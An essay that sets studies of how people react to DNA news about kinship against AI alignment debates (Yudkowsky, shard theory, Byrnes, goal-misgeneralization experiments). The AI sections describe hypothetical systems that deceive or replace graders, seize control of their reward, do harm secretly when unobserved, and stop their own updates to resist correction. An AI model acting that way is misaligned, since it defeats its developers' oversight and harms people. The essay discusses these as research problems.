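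Cutler, Murphy and colleagues (2015), in *Why Accurate Knowledge of Zygosity is Important to Twins*, came closer to testing how people react when they learn the facts. At an Australian twin festival, they recruited 121 pairs who were unsure whether they were identical or fraternal, including 30 adult pairs, and gave them DNA tests. All 30 adult pairs were identical. Ten of the 60 adults had thought they were fraternal, and five of them were extremely surprised. Most reactions across the study were positive. One 25-year-old who had guessed wrongly said that the result meant the world to her, but that she had already felt close to her sister. The survey did not measure closeness before or after the result, so it can't show whether the news increased it.

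Two pairs of twins report feeling closer since a test showed that they were identical. TwinsUK's *Stories from twins who discover their true zygosity in adulthood* describes Wendy and Gaye, who learned at 53, and Emma and Anne, who learned at 34. Emma and Anne had spent years competing and defining themselves by their differences, and they now think that knowing the truth would have helped them forgive each other. Both pairs had hoped to be identical and were writing for a twin registry.

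Emma and Anne also say they love that their children are as closely related as half-siblings, rather than ordinary first cousins, because the sisters turned out to be identical twins. They say this is why they work hard to keep the children in touch across two countries. Resemblance between the sisters explains this less easily, since the DNA test did not make the cousins look any more alike.

A larger survey fits their account. Identical twins are twice as closely related to each other's children as fraternal twins are. *Twins Reared Apart and Twins in Families* (Segal, Montoya and Becker, 2018) reports that, in a sample of 470, identical twins felt closer to their nieces and nephews than fraternal twins did, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Few aunts live with their nieces, so living together is unlikely to explain the difference. But identical twins may be closer to each other than fraternal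 twins are, and so see more of each other's children.

People can also be very close while holding a false belief about how they are related. Segal (2011), in *Zygosity Assessment by Self-Report*, describes Susan and Sarah, 20-year-old twins who agreed about nearly everything except whether they were identical. Susan thought they were fraternal because their noses and mouths differed slightly. A DNA test showed that they were identical, as Sarah had believed. Susan wrote that it was like a new world, and the result made sense of the closeness they already had.

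Nearly all such errors involve identical twins who think they are fraternal, so twins who learn the truth find out that they are more closely related than they thought. Most welcome the news. Researchers have to study other families to find out what happens when people learn that they are less closely related than they thought.

### Adults surprised by a DNA test

Millions of people have bought DNA tests to learn about their ancestry, and some discover that the man who raised them is not their biological father. They had assumed their relatedness to him was 1/2, but it is roughly zero.

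Grethel, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of unexpected paternity after direct-to-consumer DNA testing*, interviewed 27 people aged 40 to 70 who had made this discovery. They described feeling shock, fear and the loss of a genetic tie, then searching for relatives and confronting their families. Many later rebuilt their sense of who they were, partly through new family connections. The discovery also affected their trust in kinship.

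Shepard, Diamond and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Misattributed Paternity After DNA Testing*, heard similar accounts from 33 people. In 15 cases, the parents had used a sperm donor and not told the child. In the other 18, the mother either had not known who the father was or had hidden it, for example because of an affair. The main themes in both groups were grief, a search for connection and belonging, and anger at betrayal.

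DRIFTS Research Team's *Uncovering the fraud* (2025), a Quebec study of insemination fraud, gives the clearest account of what happens to the old relationship. In these cases, a clinic secretly replaces the sperm that the parents chose, sometimes with the doctor's own. The researchers found that the children's existing family ties were not replaced, although learning that a tie was not genetic was still a serious loss. Those who traced the man whose sperm the clinic had used also discovered new relatives.

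Emily, who is 31, believed her father was her genetic father until she learned that the doctor was. She says this doesn't affect her relationship with her father. She calls the doctor's other children her half-siblings and is building relationships with them, but feels no duty to have one with the doctor. She says genetics "gives you the excuse", and people create the relationship by investing in it.

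Emily's choices make sense if she is attached to the man who raised her, gives some weight to common descent, and also judges people by what they have done. Neither childhood cues nor genetic relatedness alone explains them. If she cared only about childhood cues, she would have no reason to treat adults she had never met as siblings. If she cared about people in proportion to their genetic relatedness, the doctor (r = 1/2) would matter more to her than his other children (r = 1/4), and the man who raised her would no longer matter at all.

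Joan made similar choices about Jessica and Claire. If someone values a relative both as kin and as a particular person, losing the genetic tie removes only part of that value. A newly discovered relative is valued first as kin and can later be valued as a particular person too.

The interviews can't show how common this combination is. They describe themes and don't measure how close people felt to their fathers before and after the test. They also leave out people who cared little about the result and never thought to discuss it with a researcher.

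### Parents who learn that a child is not theirs

Parents' reactions matter more for theories of kin selection than children's do, because parents usually give far more help than they receive. Swapped babies provide a few cases. A hospital in Puerto Rico switched a twin from one pair with a twin from another, and the families got their biological children back when the children were 18 months old. Segal and colleagues report that this was traumatic for the mother and father whom researchers interviewed, because they had become strongly attached to the child they had cared for and then given up. The case doesn't show how the parents would have weighed biological parentage against this attachment if there had been no legal or social pressure to exchange the children.

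Men who learn that they are not a child's genetic father provide many more cases, but they usually learn at the same time that their partner deceived them. A man who then withdraws from the child may be reacting to either discovery. Insemination fraud would provide a better test, because a doctor deceives both partners. If fathers in those families stayed as close to their children as before, much of the withdrawal after an affair would probably be due to the affair.

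Many men also raise children they know are not genetically theirs. *The cuckoldry conundrum* (2024), a review of research on fatherhood, disputes the assumption that men who raise other men's children have usually been tricked. Anthropologists distinguish the pater, or social father, from the genitor, or biological father, and in many societies people openly know that these can be different men. The review also argues that a man's care for such a child need not be wasted even in evolutionary terms, because he can gain from it, possibly by continuing his relationship with the mother. Bertamini and Lyons cite research in which men were most likely to invest in children, genetic or not, while in a relationship with the mother.

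This evidence counts strongly against the claim that fathers' care depends on believing in a genetic tie, but less strongly against the claim that such a tie adds something to their care. A man may love a stepson for his own sake while caring somewhat more about a child he knows to be his. To test that, researchers would need to compare men who knew the facts from the start with men who learned them later, and account for how long each had lived with the child. If caring for a child brings a man other benefits, his care is also weak evidence about what he values in the child.

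### Rival explanations

Someone who reacts to news about relatedness may care about something other than kinship. The most obvious alternative is that they are angry about being deceived, because many people learn at the same time that their parents lied to them for decades. Both groups that Shepard and colleagues interviewed described betrayal. In one group, the parents had agreed to use a donor and there had been no affair, so the secret itself was apparently enough to make people feel betrayed.

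If the lie causes most of the distress, children who learn the same fact early should suffer less. Shepard and colleagues summarise a study of 87 families who had used a surrogate or donated eggs, sperm or embryos, and 54 who had conceived naturally. Families who told the child before age seven reported better relationships and greater well-being in adolescence. The genetic fact is the same whether a child learns it early or late, so a difference in outcomes points to secrecy or timing. However, parents who tell their children early may be more open in general, which would improve relationships by itself.

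Deception explains why people pull away, but not why they approach strangers. Tony had good reason to be angry with a hospital, but that anger wouldn't lead him to call Claire "Sis". Deception also doesn't explain why people were more upset in the laboratory story when the baby lacked their own genes, since the laboratory had made a mistake in both versions.

Legal duty is an even weaker explanation of these welcomes. Adult twins who meet for the first time have no legal duty to each other, and Tony and Claire had none either. The law may explain other cases, such as when a man stops supporting a child because a court releases him from the obligation, or when swapped children go home because the law requires it.

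Curiosity about health and identity is a more serious rival explanation. In the study by Cutler and colleagues, 90% of adult twins gave curiosity as a reason for wanting to know their type, and 35% mentioned health. The people in the Quebec report who couldn't trace a donor complained about missing medical information. Such people value a fact about relatedness for what it reveals about themselves, and a medical file might give them all they need, but it would not satisfy someone who wants a sister. Shepard and colleagues describe a search for connection and belonging, which suggests that many people want more than information, though a wish to belong could also be a wish about oneself.

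Similarity between relatives explains the reunited twins fairly well. It works less well for Emily's half-siblings, who on average share only a quarter of their genes by descent with her, and for Emma and Anne's efforts to keep their children close. It also can't explain reactions to the laboratory story, where nobody had seen the baby. Telling pairs of lookalikes whether they are related could separate the effects of resemblance and believed kinship. If resemblance is all that matters, the news should make no difference to how much they like each other.

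Social norms are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. People grow up with stories about long-lost brothers and sayings about blood, and a person who discovers a sibling knows what others expect. Norms could explain Claire's welcome, the warmth between twins and the distress at losing a genetic father. They may also explain why knowledge seems to affect step-siblings' altruism more than their sexual aversion.

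A norm could produce this behaviour in two ways. People might follow it only to avoid criticism, in which case a fake sister who fooled everyone would do just as well as a real one. Or they might have learned from the norm to care about descent itself. A value that came from culture can still be about a fact, just as people can learn from others to care about distant strangers. Researchers can tell these apart by checking whether people still act on news about relatedness when nobody else will ever know it.

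Finally, most of these samples were self-selected. Shepard and colleagues recruited participants through Facebook and Reddit, and Cutler and colleagues found theirs at a festival for twins. People who care a lot about relatedness are more likely to buy a DNA test, attend such a festival, search for a lost twin or answer a researcher's advertisement. The studies show that facts about relatedness matter to some people even when the usual cues are absent, but they provide little evidence of how common this is.

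### False lives instead of true news

Truthful news can't show whether a person values having a sister or only believing that they have one. A test of that has to offer a convincing counterfeit, and the closest well-known example is the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. It would give people any experiences they wanted, and they would not know that the experiences were false. In a survey by the philosopher Dan Weijers, 84% refused to plug in, which suggests that they valued more than how their lives would feel. But they may also have been reluctant to leave the lives they knew. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by telling people that they were already in such a machine and asking whether they wanted to stay. When he told them that their real selves were in prison, 87% chose to stay. The figure was 46% when he told them nothing about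 their real lives, and 50% when he told them that they were really rich artists in Monaco. If contact with reality were all that mattered, almost everyone would have left. A preference for the status quo explains part of the usual refusal, though about half of the last two groups would still have given up the only life they remembered for a real one. Leaving would also have meant losing everyone they loved inside the machine, so some people may have stayed because they were attached to particular people, even after learning that those people were not real.

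## How reward signals could produce goals about the world

Everything that shaped the feelings of Tony, Emily and the reunited twins reached their brains through the senses, yet some of those feelings seem to be about biological descent, which no sense detects. Similarly, an AI system in training receives only inputs and a score, and alignment researchers disagree about whether training can reliably give it goals about anything else.

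Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that there is no known way to deliberately point an AI system's goals at particular hidden objects, events or properties in its environment using sensory inputs, rewards or loss functions (which measure the errors that training reduces). He makes this argument in item 19 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He thinks current methods, as far as they work at all, can aim a system only at fairly shallow functions of its sense data and reward.

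He considers such goals lethal in a powerful system. Any image that a webcam can show could come from a situation that is deadly to people. A system that wants only the image, or only the reward, would therefore benefit from seizing control of whatever produces it. Human graders don't solve the problem, because a system can also get a high score by deceiving or replacing them.

Yudkowsky concedes that a goal could end up being about something in the environment by accident, as human goals partly did, but he objects that developers have no way to choose the goal. Item 21 gives a reason why choosing a goal is harder than giving a system accurate beliefs. False beliefs get corrected when predictions fail, but a goal that did well in training and goes wrong elsewhere does not get corrected this way. For example, a boy who wrongly thinks that a neighbour is his cousin may change his mind when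 she is absent from a family funeral, but if he loves whoever lives in his house, regardless of descent, he will never see evidence that this love is mistaken.

### People as an existence proof

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope start from the point that Yudkowsky concedes. The genome cannot specify who a person's relatives are, and the brain circuits it builds generate reward from fairly crude signals, such as sweetness or pain. Many people still come to love their families, and most would not press a button that stimulated their reward circuits if it killed someone they loved. So at least one learning process turns crude rewards into goals about the world. In a 2023 interview with Pope, the host of the AI safety podcast AXRP described Turner and Pope's approach, shard theory, as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

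In *General alignment properties*, Turner contrasts people with AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI values only its observations, while people care about hidden things such as their dogs. People's values also survive changes in their picture of the world. Physicists who learn quantum mechanics still care about their friends. A variant of AIXI, however, might search its 50 best hypotheses for diamonds made of atoms. If it came to accept a physics without atoms, it would find no diamonds in any hypothesis, and every plan would look equally worthless.

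Critics replied that knowing a thing exists is different from knowing how to make it. One compared Turner's advice to study people to saying that nuclear forces hold a lot of untapped energy, which is true but doesn't help an engineer. Defenders answered that alignment researchers have hardly tried to learn from people, and that aircraft designers learned a lot from birds even though no bird can lift a ton.

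Another objection is that human kindness may depend on people having roughly equal power, and would not survive in a system far stronger than everyone else. Parents are a counterexample, since they have enormous power over small children and many love them. But parents also answer to neighbours and the law, and natural selection favoured kindness to one's own children unusually strongly.

The existence proof refutes the idea that a learner trained on crude rewards can care only about rewards and sense data, but Yudkowsky did not claim that, so his main point is unaffected. Turner does more damage to item 19 by arguing that developers don't know how to reliably make a system care about its sense data or its reward either. If he is right, current methods do not favour shallow goals in the way Yudkowsky supposes. But this is limited comfort, because it means that developers can't confidently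 predict either kind of goal.

### How a concept could acquire value

*Shard Theory*, an overview of the approach, treats a newborn's brain as two connected parts. One contains reward circuits fixed by the genome. The other, the neocortex, starts with random connections and learns. Much of this learning consists of predicting what the child will see, hear and feel, and the child forms concepts such as "dog" and "sister" because they improve the predictions.

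Reward strengthens whatever thoughts were active shortly before it arrived. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The sight activates the person's reward centre, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over time, this creates an influence on the person's decisions in situations involving friends. Pope and Turner call such an influence a shard. When the person later compares plans, the friendship shard makes the person favour those they expect to be good for the friendship.

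A small model with invented numbers shows how this could produce a goal about something hidden. Suppose a boy's reward circuits produce 1 unit of reward when he sees his sister smile, hears her laugh or gets a hug from her. The three events happen on separate occasions. On each of them, his learned concept "my sister is happy" is also active. He values a plan by adding up the weights w of the concepts and cues that he expects to be active if he carries it out:

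V = Σ wᵢ.

After each experience, every active weight changes by

Δw = α(R − V),

where R is the reward he received and α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. All the weights start at zero. Her happiness is active on all three kinds of occasion and each cue on only one, so her happiness gathers more of the credit. The weights settle at 0.75 for her happiness and 0.25 for each cue. If only her smile had produced reward, the concept and the cue would each have ended up with 0.5.

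The boy now values something that his reward circuits cannot detect. Secretly helping his sister while she is in another city is worth 0.75 to him, even though he will not see her smile, while watching an old video of her smiling is worth 0.25. He would therefore choose to help her, and so would pass a simple version of the counterfeit test.

The same reasoning may explain why human mothers are harder to fool than some birds. A bird that relies on one or two simple cues may feed a cuckoo or ignore a healthy chick that lacks one. A human mother's reward circuits respond to the sight, smell and sound of her baby, and "my child is well" is a simple concept that links all three. This resembles Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition, in which several separate observations each reveal the same hidden variable.

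However, varied cues do not help when two concepts are always active together. Suppose the boy also has the concept "I feel sure that she is happy", which is also active whenever he is rewarded. The weights then settle at about 0.43 for her happiness, 0.43 for his own certainty and 0.14 for each cue. He values both her happiness and his belief in it, and more rewards of the same kind will not change the proportions.

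The same process raises the question of what kin love refers to. If the boy is Tony, three concepts might be active whenever Jessica makes him happy: "my mother's child", "the girl I grew up with" and "Jessica". Each concept settles at a value of 0.3, and each cue at 0.1. Secretly helping Jessica is then worth 0.9. After the DNA test, the first concept no longer applies to her, and the value falls to 0.6. Helping Claire, whom he has never met, is already worth 0.3 because she is his mother's child.

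This matches the mixed reactions of Joan, Tony and Emily, who kept their old attachments and also welcomed strangers. But social norms or a separate kinship index could produce the same mixture, and nothing suggests that a brain divides the credit evenly.

In *The heritability of human values*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller uses behaviour genetics to criticise shard theory. If people's values differ partly because their genes differ, a crude set of circuits that everyone shares cannot fully explain those values. But genes might affect values by altering the reward circuits. A commenter on Miller's essay adds that innate rewards can change with age, as sex drive does at puberty, so a value that appears later in life may still have an innate source.

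### Reward and the wish for reward

Turner argues that reward changes how an agent thinks during training, as a chisel changes what it carves, and that the agent does not automatically come to want reward. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't particularly want lifted paws, but rewarding them helps the dog learn to stand. By the same reasoning, Turner objects to asking whether a loss function "represents" human values, because a loss function is used to change a network and does not have to specify a goal.

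For the boy, the concept "my reward circuits are active" gains weight only if that concept is active when a reward arrives. Small children don't have this concept, so they have plenty of time to become attached to other things before they learn about dopamine. When they do learn about it, they can judge the idea of stimulating their own brains by what they already care about.

Unlike children, current language models read about reinforcement learning during pre-training, before anyone rewards them, so they already have a concept of the reward or of the grader when rewards begin. They also have a concept of the user's real needs. Turner's argument shows that neither concept has to become the basis of the model's goals, but it does little to predict which one will.

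Turner regards undesired values as the central difficulty. A critic pointed out that researchers had discussed systems that earn high rewards for the wrong reasons well before shard theory appeared. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if a powerful system maximized a reward. On Turner's account, developers should instead ask which thoughts the reward will strengthen in the situations where the system receives it.

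### Imprinting as a model

Innate reward systems pose a problem that did not arise in the boy's example. The genome has to build the reward circuits before the brain has learned anything, and a concept such as "sister" could end up anywhere in the learned network. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, suggests that brains solve this through what he calls correlation-guided proxy matching, which generalises imprinting in birds.

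The process begins with an innate detector for a simple cue that usually accompanies the intended object. In a gosling, this cue might be a large moving thing nearby soon after hatching. Meanwhile, the learned part of the brain forms more detailed representations. The brain then finds the learned representation that is most often active at the same time as the detector, and connects it to the motivation system. From then on, this representation can replace the detector, and the gosling recognises its mother from angles and distances at which the detector would fail.

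Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes brain anatomy that would suit such a process. The article divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem that supplies rewards. The steering subsystem needs its own senses, including a mostly innate visual system, the superior colliculus, which is separate from the visual cortex. Birds whose parents feed them may have reward signals that help them imprint on their parents and follow them.

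In human siblings, the innate detector might respond to the sight of one's mother caring for a newborn. The learned representation that best matches the detector would then determine what the child comes to love. If that representation is of one particular baby, the child becomes attached to that individual, as goslings do through imprinting. Tony's welcome of Claire would require the detector to match a more general concept, such as "my mother's child", or would have to come from a separate source.

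Cannell's proposal implies that a crude signal for training an AI can be inaccurate in places, as long as it singles out the right concept while the connection forms. Jessica's family shows how this can fail, because every sign that pointed to her as Joan's daughter also pointed to an unrelated baby living in the house.

### When the rewards keep coming

The boy's training ended once his weights had settled, but real learners keep receiving rewards. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes (2025) examines how this affects their goals. He has in mind a future kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns roughly as he thinks a brain does.

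Such a system has two learning processes. One improves its beliefs about the world, as when a person learns that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. The other changes what it wants, as when a person tries a new activity and enjoys it. Together they gradually bring the system's desires closer to whatever the reward function rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. If rewards depend on human approval, the system may eventually learn to force people to approve.

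Suppose the boy again has the single concept with a weight of 0.75, and now helps his sister secretly ten times. He sees no smile and gets no reward, so with α = 0.2 the weight on her happiness shrinks by a fifth each time and ends at about 0.08. If he alternates between secret help and visits, the weight on her happiness eventually falls to 0 and the weight on each cue rises to 1. He would then prefer the old video to helping her, so his goal about the world would have turned back into a goal about the signal.

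Most people do not seem to lose interest in absent friends this way. Byrnes illustrates the puzzle with an all-powerful being called Omega, who offers him small benefits for hurting distant aliens. No one will ever know, and the aliens are too far away for any signal from them to reach him. Byrnes would still refuse to destroy a planet of them to get his spouse a bubble tea. An AI system that loses reward only when someone catches it would learn, through small violations at first, that it can benefit from doing harm in secret.

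He explains this by proposing that human rewards depend partly on what a person is thinking. He suggests that the brain has an innate detector for other people, based on faces, voices and touch, and a learned model that predicts when the detector will respond. The brain updates this model only when another person is present. But the model also responds to thoughts about absent people, so imagining their suffering is unpleasant. In the boy's case, pausing updates whenever his sister is away would keep the weight on her happiness at 0.75.

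Byrnes offers this as a simplified hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. A commenter objects that people tolerated slavery for most of history, even though many saw enslaved people suffer every day. On this view, much of morality comes from culture and reasoning, and less of it from innate responses to other people than Byrnes supposes. Kin love fits Byrnes's hypothesis better, because it appears in many cultures and often survives long separations, but people also learn from their culture who counts as family.

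Pausing updates also has drawbacks. Byrnes compares the mechanism to a fear of spiders that survives thousands of harmless encounters because the thought of a spider is enough to trigger it. Desires that stop changing too early may depend on accidents of what the system learned first. He sees a more serious risk that the concepts behind these desires will not extend to new situations as people would wish. A person deciding what counts as "human flourishing" in an unfamiliar case, or whether a child whose mind has been moved to silicon is still their child, can consult their own social instincts. An AI system without those instincts may extend the concept quite differently.

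A capable system might also stop the updates itself to preserve its current goals. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he does not want to start craving them, and a father might refuse a drug that would end his love for his children. This behaviour is desirable if the system's early goals are the right ones, but it prevents developers from correcting them if they are wrong.

### Two ways to map the analogy

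Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and his critics is about which part of human history corresponds to AI training.

| In AI training | Evolution as the model | A single lifetime as the model |
|---|---|---|
| The training procedure | Natural selection | Learning in one person's brain |
| The training signal | Differences in reproduction | Reward from innate circuits |
| The trained system | People and their evolved motives | One adult and that adult's values |
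| The developers | No counterpart | Natural selection, which shaped the reward circuits |

Yudkowsky uses evolution as an example because it is the only known case in which an outer process of trial and selection produced a general intelligence. He argues that selection optimized people strictly for inclusive fitness, yet they do not pursue it. They became able to land on the Moon, while their goals became less closely tied to fitness.

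On this mapping, kin love is a warning. Selection favoured help in proportion to relatedness, but it mostly produced feelings that respond to cues. Those feelings usually direct help to relatives, but they can fail when babies are swapped at birth. An AI system would likewise acquire goals that fit its training but diverge from the intended target when conditions changed. Reactions to DNA tests complicate the warning because some people do adjust when they learn the facts, although nobody does so by calculating their relatedness to every stranger.

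Pope objects that selection and training act on different things. Natural selection could change only the genome, which specifies a learning process and some reward circuits. People's values then formed during their lives. He compares shaping values this way to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by adjusting the shape of its fuselage before takeoff, without knowing where the airport is. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, directly changes the numbers that determine the network's decisions, in whatever direction reduces its errors.

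A critic of Pope replied that gradient descent is just as blind as evolution. No part of a network is labelled "values", and gradient descent keeps any small change that improves the results, whatever that change does inside the network. The critic argued that the outcome could be as untidy as anything evolution built. Pope answered that the important difference is the extra stage between genome and behaviour, which remains however untidy the search is.

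Turner also prefers the lifetime mapping. Brains differ from AI systems in many ways, but he thinks evolution differs from AI training even more in nearly all of them. On this mapping, kin love shows that a learner can come to care about absent people, and perhaps about descent, even though its reward circuits detect neither.

That is only partly encouraging, because Turner says that human values are failures of alignment with the human reward system, and that this has happened billions of times. A parent who values a child more than the pleasure of seeing the child has departed from the reward signal. Developers would welcome such a departure if the reward was only a tool for teaching the system to help people, but not if it captured exactly what they wanted.

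The lifetime mapping can also support the pessimistic view that designers will be surprised by what they build. In one version, a designer called Ev builds the first human beings and wants them to leave many descendants. She gives them sensible drives, such as a liking for sugar and a dislike of injury, tests them on the savannah and leaves them alone for 100,000 years. When she returns, they are drinking cola, exploring imaginary landscapes in video games and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she designed. Ev would also have had good reason to make children love any baby their mother nursed, but she would not have thought of maternity wards, where babies can be switched by mistake.

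### Dense supervision and sparse selection

Zack Davis presents the argument as a fictional dialogue in *The Standard Analogy*. Doomimir expects AI to go badly wrong, while Simplicia thinks that developers can learn to control the results of training. Doomimir points out that parents in industrial societies can help their children in many ways that do nothing to spread their genes. Simplicia replies that natural selection gave very sparse feedback, based only on which genes became more common, so the motives it produced depended on many accidents of the ancestral environment.

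Developers can give a language model far more guidance than evolution gave humans, because the model learns from billions of examples that each specify what output should follow a given input. Simplicia argues that such dense supervision leaves much less room for strange motives, particularly because neural networks seem to favour simple functions that fit the data. She also questions the usual description of evolution. We say that farmers breed cows for milk, not for fitness. Described the same way, evolution selected for mating, gathering food and making allies, and people still do those things. By this standard, a boy who loves the baby his mother nurses is doing what selection trained him to do, even if the baby is not his sister.

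Doomimir gives examples of selective breeding that had unintended results. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer eggs. Selecting insects for small populations led them to eat larvae instead of having fewer young. Simplicia thinks these examples are a reason to think carefully about what one is selecting for, while Doomimir thinks they are a reason to doubt that anyone can do so.

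Suppose a learner's goal in the case of kin love could concern either relatedness or a shared home. Dense supervision can't distinguish the two goals if both call for the same action in every example, however many there are. The learner needs examples where they call for different actions, such as adopted siblings at home and full siblings raised elsewhere, with a training signal that follows the intended goal. Unlike natural selection, developers can produce such examples deliberately.

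They can do so only where they know the right answer. If graders approve of code because it looks correct, more grading teaches the system more precisely what looks correct to graders. Doomimir makes this point about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. He says its results seem good because the training selected for seeming good. Simplicia replies that this step usually makes only modest changes to a model that first learned from human writing, and that developers often penalise the model for straying far from what it would have written before. The penalty limits how far a system can exploit its graders, but it does not show whether a system that gives acceptable answers has the goal of helping people or of pleasing them.

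### The grandchildren debate

Pope thinks much of the gap between human values and fitness arose because our ancestors had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so no reward circuit could have strengthened it. Modern people can learn the concept, but by then their values have formed around other things. Language models already have concepts of kindness and helpfulness when developers begin to reward them, so Pope's explanation of the human case would not apply to them.

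Commenters debated this idea under *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used*, an essay on whether current training methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), could produce reliably aligned systems. A defender of the essay argued that evolution had no compact way to make people value genetic fitness more, whereas training could in principle find a network's concept of kindness and increase its influence.

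The critic answered that our ancestors did understand grandchildren. The number of surviving grandchildren is a much better guide to fitness than hunger, curiosity or status, but evolution did not make it our main motive. The critic felt a little happier imagining two grandchildren than none, but worse imagining a hundred, and on most days cared more about reading books. Someone who wanted as many grandchildren as possible would probably have higher fitness, especially today. So having a concept does not mean a selection process can easily attach a strong motive to it.

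Several things might have prevented it. Planning for grandchildren takes long calculations about friendships, food and rivals, which may have been beyond our ancestors or not worth the effort. Evolution also has to work with existing motives, and perhaps no small genetic change would have strengthened this one. The critic expected most of these obstacles to affect AI training in some form, though a network's parameters shape its concepts more directly than genes shape thoughts.

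The defender accepted part of this and set out three conditions for a motive to spread. People must sometimes want the thing and plan for it, the plans must succeed, and the genome must have some way to adjust how often this happens. Inclusive fitness failed the first condition. Grandchildren may have met it but failed one of the others. The defender admitted that this made the theory consistent with the evidence but did not make it a better explanation than its rivals.

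Timing is another likely obstacle. Grandchildren arrive decades after most of the decisions that made them possible, so innate rewards seldom occur while a person is thinking about how many they will have. A sibling's smile comes within seconds of a kind act. A concept in the boy's model gains almost no weight if it is hardly ever active when reward arrives, however well he understands it. AI developers have more freedom because they can reward a system for a single step of a task that would take months to finish.

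The debate also conflates whether a motive exists with how strong it is. The critic's pleasure at imagining two grandchildren suggests that the concept did acquire some value, though not unlimited value. Kinship looks similar. People had the concept of a sibling long before anyone knew about genes, and some act on it when no childhood cue is present, but very few organise their lives around it. An AI system's modest concern for the user's real needs might be enough when nothing competes with it, but fail when the system can get a higher score by other means.

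If training can't be trusted to attach the motive, developers might attach it by hand. In 2023, Byrnes proposed that researchers find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside a trained system and edit the system to strongly desire whatever matched that concept. John Wentworth had suggested something similar a year earlier. Byrnes has since become more pessimistic, because the concept would keep changing as the system learned more about the world, and the system's desires would change too.

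## Experiments that separate proxy from target in trained systems

The disagreement about which goals training produces is partly empirical, and researchers have tested it on small systems with a setup like the mix-up in Joan's family. They train an agent in situations where a proxy and the target always occur together, then separate the two and record which one the agent pursues.

Success in training does not show whether a system has learned the target or a proxy for it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training but conflict badly elsewhere, a procedure that judges agents only by their training performance may produce one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal. The proof does not show that this outcome is likely.

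### Coins, keys and cheese

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the founding experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin against the wall at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

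The skill matters because we could learn nothing about the goal of an agent that merely broke down. Langosco and colleagues made the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of a path through a grid, that the agent was heading for some goal or that it was following a fixed rule for choosing its next move from what was in front of it. They generated paths to imitate each kind of failure. The goal explanation had a probability above 99.9% for paths that led reliably to where the goal used to be, and about 7% for paths that wandered at random from any unfamiliar starting point.

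Placing the coin at a random location in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. The agents could evidently learn to pursue the coin, but training did not favor this when running to the right worked equally well.

It is less clear whether agents that had only seen the coin at the end pursued it at all. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible, and their agents missed it slightly less often. But when Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and made the coin invisible, their agent scored almost the same as before. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on a possible remedy, reports a 3.63% advantage for a standard agent and suggests that the agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

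Langosco and colleagues also used an earlier version of the keys-and-chests game, in which opening a chest used up a key and was the only way to earn a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

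The researchers expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to detect or more frequent than the target. Keys fit because the agent finds them more often than it opens chests. A shared childhood home, as a proxy for kinship, is also present every day.

In a third game, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner, so the corner was no longer a perfect guide. The agents still relied on it unless the region was quite large.

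### Shields, sums and a bad guide

Shah and colleagues found the same failure in other kinds of system. Their definition requires that the system's behaviour amounts to doing some unintended task well, and that the system could quickly be tuned to do the intended one. The system does not have to contain anything like a representation of a goal.

In one of their games, an agent earned points for apples and lost them when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed any monster that ran into them. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In test games of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. An agent trained on games of 100 steps had seen levels without monsters and did not make this mistake.

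Gopher, a language model, failed in a similar way without any reinforcement learning. Researchers showed it ten worked examples in which it had to ask a user for the values of two unknown letters before calculating their sum. When the sum had no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, the model still asked a question first, such as what 6 was.

In the experiment most relevant to kin love, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. It gained points for each correct visit and lost points for each wrong one. During training, a guide often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the route. The researchers then replaced the guide with one that always used a wrong order. The agent kept following despite losing points, and did far worse than it would have by moving at random.

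Unlike the agents in CoinRun, this one had evidence of its mistake. The game displayed the agent's latest reward, so the agent could in principle have noticed that the guide was wrong and explored by itself. But the guide had never been wrong during training, so the agent had no chance to learn that penalties could mean the guide was unreliable. The agent may not have cared about the correct order, or it may not have understood what the penalties meant.

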